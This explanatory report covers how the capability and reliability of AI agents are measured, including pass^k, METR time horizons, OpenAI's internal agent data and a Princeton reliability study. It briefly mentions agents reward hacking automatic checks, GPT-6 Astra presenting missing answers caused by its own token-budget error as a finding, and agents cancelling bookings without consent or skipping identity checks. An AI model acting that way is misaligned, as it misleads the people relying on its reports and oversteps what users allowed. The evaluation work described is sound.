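# Capability and reliability in current AI systems

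## What is the difference between a capable system and a reliable one?

An AI system's capability is what it can do at its best or on average, and researchers usually report it as a success rate on a set of tasks. Its reliability is how dependably it performs: whether repeated runs agree, whether small changes disrupt its performance, whether users can foresee its failures, and how much harm those failures do. A system can be very capable but much less reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes models that reach breakthrough results in mathematics and programming but still occasionally fail at elementary tasks.

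These systems run on language models, which are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train to follow instructions. A model produces its answer piece by piece and normally picks each piece partly by chance, so the same request can lead to different answers. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. It needs software called a scaffold to supply the tools, return their results to the model and start the next step. People compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

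Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the scaffold together. The score therefore measures how the two perform in combination. The guide also distinguishes what an agent writes from what it has done. A flight-booking agent may finish by writing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

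### The four parts of reliability

A benchmark result is usually one number, the share of tasks that a system solved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, argues that this number leaves out most of what users need to know, and divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and limited severity. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain these four parts by describing a reliable coworker, who does not get something right today and wrong tomorrow, copes when conditions are imperfect, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix.

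Consistency means that repeated runs of the same task give the same result. A customer-service agent is inconsistent if it approves a refund on Monday and refuses an identical request on Tuesday. A consistent agent can still be wrong, for example if it refuses every valid refund. Consistency is also not always desirable, since few people want a creative writing assistant that produces the same story every time.

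Robustness means that performance holds when wording, data formats or tools change slightly. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" is not robust. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tests this by comparing a model's accuracy on the original wording of questions with a stricter score, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly across all the rewordings. The strict score was consistently lower. Some drop is almost inevitable under such a demanding rule, and the gap shrinks for stronger models, but it was still visible among models with high accuracy. Models also answered some questions wrongly as first worded but correctly in at least one other wording, so they had the ability but the original wording failed to bring it out.

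Predictability means that users can tell in advance, or at least at the time, when the system is likely to fail. A coding agent is predictable if the changes it marks as doubtful are the ones that turn out to contain bugs. If an agent reports 70% confidence in every change and gets 70% of them right, its stated confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help users decide which changes to check.

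Limited severity means that the harm is small when the system fails. A coding agent's failure is mild if it leaves an untidy comment in a program, but severe if it wipes the customer database.

Not everyone counts severity as part of reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) draws on traditional software engineering and separates reliability from safety, because frequent harmless errors make a service unreliable without making it dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues partly share this view, since they score severity but leave it out of their overall reliability figure. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because both sides want information about severity.

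Zhao's main claim, which matters more in practice, is that reliability always concerns specified users and conditions of use, so no model has a single reliability that holds everywhere. An agent that reliably handles one shop's simple orders may do badly with another shop's customers. A benchmark score is evidence about a deployment if the benchmark's tasks match the intended use, or if there is a good argument connecting the two.

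### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents attempt a benchmark of 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30. Agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Both average 70%, and nobody could tell them apart from the score of a single run. A second run would show the difference, because agent A would solve exactly the same tasks again, while agent B would get a different result on about 42 of the 100 (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42).

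Researchers describe this difference with a pair of measures. The chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds is pass@k. The chance that all k attempts succeed is pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k". If an agent solves a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. For agent A, p is 1 on 70 tasks and 0 on the other 30, so extra attempts change nothing. For agent B, p is 0.7 on every task.

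| Attempts (k) | Agent A, pass@k | Agent A, pass^k | Agent B, pass@k | Agent B, pass^k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | 2.8% |

Agent B is the better choice wherever someone can easily check attempts and discard the bad ones. A programmer with thorough automated tests can rerun agent B until the tests pass, which takes about 1.4 attempts on average and almost never more than five. Agent A would still fail 30 tasks however often the programmer reran it. Pass@k therefore suits code generation, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early coding model Codex, used it to score programs against such tests.

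Customer service is different, because an agent normally gets one attempt at a refund request, and the refund takes effect whether or not it was correct. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated retail and airline customers, introduced pass^k for such work. If five customers make the same request, agent A will handle either all five correctly or none, while agent B will handle all five correctly only about one time in six.

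Once a company has found the 30 tasks that agent A cannot do, it can give those to its staff and leave the other 70 to the agent. This doesn't work for agent B, because any request might be among the day's failures. Staff would have to check all 100 to catch about 30 mistakes, which may take as much effort as doing the work themselves. The plan for agent A does assume that someone can recognise when a new request belongs to one of the 30 failing kinds, which is trivial on a fixed benchmark but often the hard part with real customers. It would be much easier if the agent's confidence dropped on the requests it was likely to fail.

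In practice nobody knows p, and testers have to estimate it from a limited number of trials. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials at a task, the estimate of pass^k in *τ-bench* is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of groups that contain only failures. Take an agent that succeeds in three trials out of five, with k = 3. There are ten ways to choose three trials from the five, and only one of them picks out the three successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 10%. The obvious shortcut, raising the observed success rate of 0.6 to the third power, gives 21.6%, and on average this shortcut makes agents look more consistent than they are. The Codex paper documents the corresponding error for pass@k, where the shortcut gives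 figures that are consistently too low.

### Where real agents fall

For any given average score, agent A's pattern yields the highest possible pass^k and agent B's the lowest. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks in realistic product settings, the model Kimi-K3 had the best average over three attempts, 73.8%. With that average, an agent like A would have a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 73.8% each, while an agent like B would have 98.2% and 40.2%. Kimi-K3's actual figures were 87.6% and 58.8%, roughly midway between the two patterns. It solved about 59% of the tasks every time and 12% never, and on the remaining 29% it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

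*E-Bench* gives an agent credit only if it makes exactly the right changes to the product's data. Some of the failures may therefore be near misses, but on a live product a near miss would still leave a wrong entry in somebody's account.

Consistency can also decide which model is best. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of how well models interpret scientific images, ran each of its 161 tasks three times. Models solved similar numbers of tasks overall, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first, answering 103 tasks correctly all three times, two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

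AI models can be unreliable even on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote groups of four closely related questions that most people can answer, and tested models on them repeatedly. They distinguish a "capability ceiling", what a model gets right at least once, from a "reliability floor", what it gets right every time. The five best models reached 100% on the ceiling measure but averaged 85.8% on the floor measure, so they were able to answer the questions but did not always do so. The researchers built the groups from questions that at least one recent model had gotten wrong, so the 85.8% probably understates how reliable these models are on easy questions in general.

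### The same failure rate, different damage

Even pass^k gives every failure the same weight. Suppose two coding agents each fail on two tasks in 100. One writes dates in the wrong format, which a colleague can fix in a minute. The other deletes a file that nobody had backed up. Both score 98% and could have the same pass^k, but any sensible owner would prefer the first.

One remedy is to multiply the chance of a harmful failure by its severity, as Rabanser and colleagues do. But this gives a one-in-two chance of wasting a minute the same score as a one-in-a-thousand chance of wasting more than eight hours, and a business might accept the first risk but refuse to run a system with the second. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any worsening in severity as a separate constraint, which good scores elsewhere cannot offset.

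Aviation and nuclear engineers separated reliability from average performance decades ago, largely because of what their equipment has to do. A reactor's protection system must work on the rare day when the reactor has to shut down, however well it performs on other days. Engineers therefore require it to respond identically every time conditions warrant a shutdown, and the US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for the computers involved. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour, and requires tests of sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.

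Nuclear risk assessments model thousands of ways a plant could fail and estimate how likely each is. Aviation sorts failures by severity and sets numerical targets for the worst. Rabanser and colleagues report that these fields and the car industry arrived independently at the same four concerns, which is a fair reason to think the list doesn't just reflect one research group's preferences. The methods are harder to apply to AI agents than the concerns are. Engineers can specify in advance what inputs a shutdown system will receive and how it should respond, but an agent takes almost any request in ordinary language and may respond in many different ways.

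### Jaggedness

AI systems that do difficult work well often fail at easy work, whereas an employer can usually trust a person who has done difficult work to do easy work well too. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, meaning that a system is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. Kelly and colleagues credit the related phrase "jagged frontier" to work by Dell'Acqua and others in 2023.

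Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, illustrates jaggedness with mathematics and clocks. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test of reading the time from pictures of analogue clocks, the best model in March 2026 was right 50.6% of the time, against about 90% for people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Different models earned the medal and the clock score, so the comparison is better evidence of unevenness across the field than within any one system.

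Jaggedness is different from inconsistency. Agent A could be extremely jagged, with all 30 of its failures on tasks a child could do, and still give the same result every time. A company that knew which tasks it failed could work around them. But people tend to guess a system's weak spots from what they find hard themselves, which is a poor guide when the system is jagged.

The weak spots also change over time. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best ClockBench score had risen to 66.7% by September 2026, from 13.3% when the test appeared a year earlier. A company that had ruled out using AI to read clocks in 2025 would need to test it again. It would also need to retest the tasks that used to go well, since a new model can do worse on some of them. Anthropic recommends keeping a permanent set of tasks that an agent has already mastered, with an expected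 pass rate of nearly 100%. Once a task is in the set, testers ask "Can we still do this reliably?" instead of "Can we do this at all?"

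## How well do AI agents do software work, and what do the scores leave out?

In November 2026, the best public AI agents succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours and whose results a program can check. In the same month, OpenAI reported that the agents its own researchers use finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. Both figures describe leading systems doing technical work, but the task lengths differ by roughly a factor of ten. Different ways of counting tasks, successes and hours of human work explain some of that gap, though probably not all of it.

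### How METR measures a time horizon

The 27-hour figure is a time horizon, which is the length of task that a system is expected to complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) explains the original version, which uses a 50% success rate. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the results and explains the procedure.

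METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and requires no knowledge of a project's history. In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). One eight-hour task, described on the blog emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program by moving calculations onto graphics chips.

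Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

To test an AI agent, METR chooses a scaffold that suits the model and adjusts that scaffold on separate practice tasks, so the results reflect a tuned setup. The agent then attempts each task six times, from scratch each time. Reviewers look for reward hacking, where the agent passes the automatic check without doing the work, and correct the scores for those runs.

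Each task now has a length and a success rate, and METR fits a logistic curve through them. The curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

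OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures that the forum user tdo relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Those two points give a β of about 0.8, so the curve predicts success on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

People often misread the measure. An agent with a 27-hour horizon usually works for much less than 27 hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would also count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could split them up. Its idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

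### The results of November 2026

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the collection had few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for those were more often guesses. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

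METR therefore added harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

A horizon at 80% success would be much shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio held for the best models of November 2026, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about five hours, which is still most of a working day.

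METR also tried tasks that need judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

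Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. But the 27-hour horizon comes from tasks that a program can check, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train models on. The horizon is a poor guide to how well an agent would design a good test, which is also part of ordinary software work.

### What a 50% horizon hides

In METR's data, GPT-5 falls between an agent that always solves the same tasks and one that has the same chance of success on every task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

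Retrying therefore helps less than one might expect from a 50% success rate. Repeated attempts would raise GPT-5's success on these tasks from about half to about two-thirds, provided someone could recognise a correct result. A user who needed success every time could rely on GPT-5 for about a third of the tasks, but would have to know in advance which ones. Task length would be little help in identifying them, because all the tasks take people a similar time.

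GPT-5 would probably fail some of the tasks in that third if METR ran them more often, because an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task would still succeed on all six runs slightly more than half the time (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). Very high success rates are hard to measure, which is also why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

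The horizon also depends on METR's mix of tasks. METR has found similar growth but very different horizons in other fields, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Automatic tests check whether code works but miss a lot of what makes it acceptable. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, uses reported bugs from open-source projects and counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests. Maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, citing code quality and breaches of convention.

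If reviewers rejected about half of the code that passed the tests at every task length, an agent working at its 50% horizon, where it passes the tests half the time, would produce acceptable code only 25% of the time. To produce acceptable code 50% of the time, it would have to pass the tests almost every time, which agents manage only on much shorter tasks. Counting only acceptable code would therefore make the horizon much shorter, even though the agent had not changed.

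This probably overstates the problem. Maintainers also reject human contributions, and they often explain why so the contributor can revise the code and resubmit it. An agent could do the same, but somebody still has to read the code and write the comments, which uses up part of the time the agent saved.

The maintainers' verdicts fit METR's other findings. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

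### Tests on real jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks it does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It marked the results against the standards it applies to employees. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

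Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. They could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style to copy.

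Partial credit can mislead because one error can invalidate a report's conclusion, however many other requirements the report meets. For example, in a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too small a token budget, which caps how much text they can produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

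Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that agents may not check their own work reliably.

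Averages like these can understate how much of Epoch's work agents can do, because Epoch removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

The Remote Labor Index gives agents 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, with much of the work outside software, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard, and about 36% were incomplete or malformed. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

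That is a very large improvement in about a year. But at that rate, if a client gave Fable 5.2 all 240 projects, its work would fall short of a professional's on about 141 of them, and the client would have to find out which ones.

### What happens inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on the work its own researchers give to agents. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under people's direction and can handle clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take a skilled researcher days.

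The definition concerns capability, and it allows people to step in along the way. OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents finish without help. According to EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

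Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model. They succeeded on an estimated 25% of jobs that involved inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also reports OpenAI's view that humans remain central to AI development.

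An agent that needs help with a task might still save a researcher hours. If it does nine-tenths of the job and then needs one correction, the task is left out of the unassisted count, just as it would be if the agent had achieved nothing.

The kind of curve METR uses can convert these percentages into rough time horizons. The table uses 2.8 hours as the typical task length in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one.

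| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

A curve with two adjustable numbers will always pass exactly through two points, so this fit does not test whether the curve has the right shape. The 80% horizons also lie far below the lengths that the two bands cover. The horizons are therefore rough, but they help make sense of a dispute that began within days of OpenAI's report.

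### Do the internal data contradict the horizon charts?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks mislead because their makers need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which steers them away from messy real work. Influential forecasts extend METR's trend and conclude that AI systems will soon complete tasks that take people years. Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show impressive systems that fall far short of those charts, and that the gap is growing.

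The argument rests on a comparison of time horizons at 80% success. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, into METR horizons. For matching models, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. A similar conversion for the best models on September 1 gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The 16 minutes in the table above is close to the OpenAI figure, so Naam's reading of the internal data looks reasonable.

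The 26.7-hour figure on the other side of the comparison is weaker. If it is an 80% horizon, like the internal figures that Naam compares it with, it is about as long as the horizon that METR reported in November at only 50% success. The conversion therefore seems to give a much longer horizon than METR's measurements support. Assuming GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons, those measurements imply that the best public models would manage about five hours at 80% success, about 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. At 50% success, the gap is about twelvefold, 27 hours against 2 hours 15 minutes.

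Naam's addendum considers three objections, including that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. This objection has some merit, because a model can owe its overall score to skills that matter little for software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 points to 164, but trailed it on software by 164 to 167. Still, a conversion error would have to be enormous to explain the whole 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at METR's current rate.

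Anthropic may be far ahead, but its models are missing from the comparison. Naam complains that the company hasn't released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot tell. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as the older GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that the choice of model matters, but a twofold difference is much too small to close a gap of this size.

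The objection about impossible tasks matters most for the 80% figures. METR timed most of its tasks by having people complete them, so most are known to be possible. But a researcher at OpenAI may ask for something impossible, such as reproducing a result that was a fluke. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are, it must succeed on all the others, and above 20% no agent can have an 80% horizon.

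A ceiling of this kind would fit the results in the table, where the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Unreliability on short, feasible tasks would also fit, and is closer to Naam's reading. To tell the two explanations apart, OpenAI would need to find out how many of the same tasks, as written, its own staff could have finished.

Changes in what people delegate also make the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI's September post describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks. If October's four-hour jobs were harder than March's, the rise in success understates how much the agents improved. But researchers may also have learned which jobs to keep for themselves, which would make the rise overstate the improvement.

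METR and OpenAI also measure human hours differently. METR times people who are new to the task, and acknowledges that this probably overstates how long an expert with the right background would need. OpenAI's bands are based on estimates of human effort. If those estimates assume an experienced researcher who needs only a third of a newcomer's time, METR's 27 hours would correspond to nine of OpenAI's, and the twelvefold gap at 50% would fall to fourfold.

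So the two kinds of number are too different for any single ratio between them to mean much, and the ratios in the hundreds are the least trustworthy. But Naam is right about how people use the charts. METR itself warns against treating a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary research work that an agent can do alone, and the internal data suggest that forecasters who do so are making a large mistake.

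Neither horizon helps a manager much with a particular job to hand over. In OpenAI's October data, the type of task affected unassisted success more than its length did. The success rate was 35% for the longer band of tasks and 46% for the shorter one, while the gap between writing serving code and monitoring a training run was 54 percentage points.

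## Has reliability improved as fast as capability?

Reliability has improved since 2024, but more slowly than capability. The main evidence is the Princeton study that divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and limited severity. Rabanser and colleagues measured all four in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, and concluded that rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

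Reliability has also improved unevenly. Newer agents estimate their overall success rate more accurately and break far fewer rules. But on open-ended tasks they are no better at recognising which of their answers are wrong, and some are still about as likely as older agents to succeed on one run and fail on the next.

The concern is older than today's agents. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature* in 2024. The Princeton result is milder, since the newer agents are more reliable than the older ones in most respects.

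### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

The study tested every agent on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, consists of questions that take several steps, such as searching the web, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. People usually get more than 90% of them right. The study used 165 of these questions and counted an answer only if it matched the correct one. The second benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings. The agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should.

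The researchers planned five attempts at each task under identical conditions. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, to zero. Results still varied, because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change a model's output. A product that runs at a higher temperature may be less consistent than the agents in the study.

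The researchers then varied the conditions. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each task five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and fragments such as "latest census pls". In separate tests, they changed the format of the data, for example from a departure time of 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, and made some of the agents' tools return errors.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the run records for broken rules. On τ-bench, violations included refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check and cancelling a booking without the customer's consent.

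### How the scores work

To score outcome consistency, the researchers take the share of runs that succeeded on a task, p, and calculate

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds on all five runs or fails all five, because the formula treats success and failure alike. Four successes give 0.36, because 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and 0.6² = 0.36. Three give 0.04. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

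These scores are easier to interpret as disagreement between runs. With five runs per task, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is 0.625 × (1 − score). On two runs of a benchmark, an agent with a score of 0.84 would get different results on about 10% of the tasks, and one with a score of 0.60 would get different results on about 25%.

An earlier draft of the study made agents look less consistent than they were. Its formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as three. Four readers independently noticed the mistake and the researchers corrected it, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page.

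The full consistency score also covers whether agents take the same kinds of actions, in the same order and at a similar cost. Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75.

Predictability has two components, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. Tasks are grouped by confidence, and each group's gap is the difference between its average confidence and its success rate. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

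Suppose agents C and D each handle ten refund requests and get seven right. Agent C reports 70% confidence every time, so its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is only 0.5. Agent D reports 95% on the seven it got right and 85% on the three it got wrong. It is badly overconfident, with a calibration score of 0.71, but its discrimination is perfect. The company could catch all three mistakes by sending staff every request on which D reports less than 90% confidence.

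The study's overall predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Agent C gets 0.79 and agent D gets 0.78, so this score hardly separates two agents that would be very different to work with.

Overall reliability is the plain average of three parts:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

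The researchers calculate safety, their name for limited severity, separately:

safety = 1 − (share of runs that break a rule × average severity of those runs)

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* illustrates why safety is left out of the overall reliability average. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about one run in 16. The average severity of these violations was 0.60, on a scale where 0.25 is minor, 0.5 is medium and 1 is serious. GPT-5.5 still scored 0.96 for safety. Including that score would have raised its overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90, and a company that looked only at the average would not notice the violations.

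### What improved on open-ended tasks

Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, were both designed to be fast and cheap. From the earlier model to the later one, average accuracy across the two benchmarks rose from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

The next table, with figures from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, compares three more recent models with their predecessors.

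| Model | Released | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
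| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Calibration improved and discrimination got worse in all three pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence ratings are fairly close to how often it succeeds overall, but they give almost no indication of which answers are wrong. Giving every question a 79% chance, the model's average success rate, would have scored 0.84 for predictability, compared with 0.80 for the model's own ratings.

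Calibration can also overshoot, leaving a model underconfident. Rabanser and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.5 as especially well calibrated on GAIA, but its successor, Opus 4.7, was consistently underconfident on the same benchmark. Users of an underconfident agent waste time checking good work, which is usually less harmful than trusting bad work.

Consistency depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but two runs of GPT-5.5 would still disagree on about a quarter of them. The figure is about 10% for the two newer Gemini models, down from 17% for their predecessors. This improvement makes the study's description of consistency as low across all models look too broad.

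Agents also vary in how they reach an answer. From run to run, they tend to choose similar kinds of actions but take them in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues see as a weakness in planning. Their use of time, money and tool calls varies too. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA means that this use typically varied by about half of the average between runs of the same task.

Rewording the questions still lowers scores noticeably. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratio of 0.88 means its score fell from 79% to about 70% when the questions contained typos and informal phrasing. Most leading models lost very little on τ-bench, probably because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may start a different web search and never recover.

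Most models scored close to 1 when tools returned errors, but the test was mild, so the scores are weak evidence of how agents would handle a real outage. The test software made 20% of calls fail. In the published procedure, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. A lasting error therefore reached the agent on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021), and an agent that made ten calls would usually encounter none.

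### Customer service and serious violations

Progress was clearer on τ-bench. The table combines the GPT-5.5 figures with those from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
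| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Runs that broke a rule | 64.1% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
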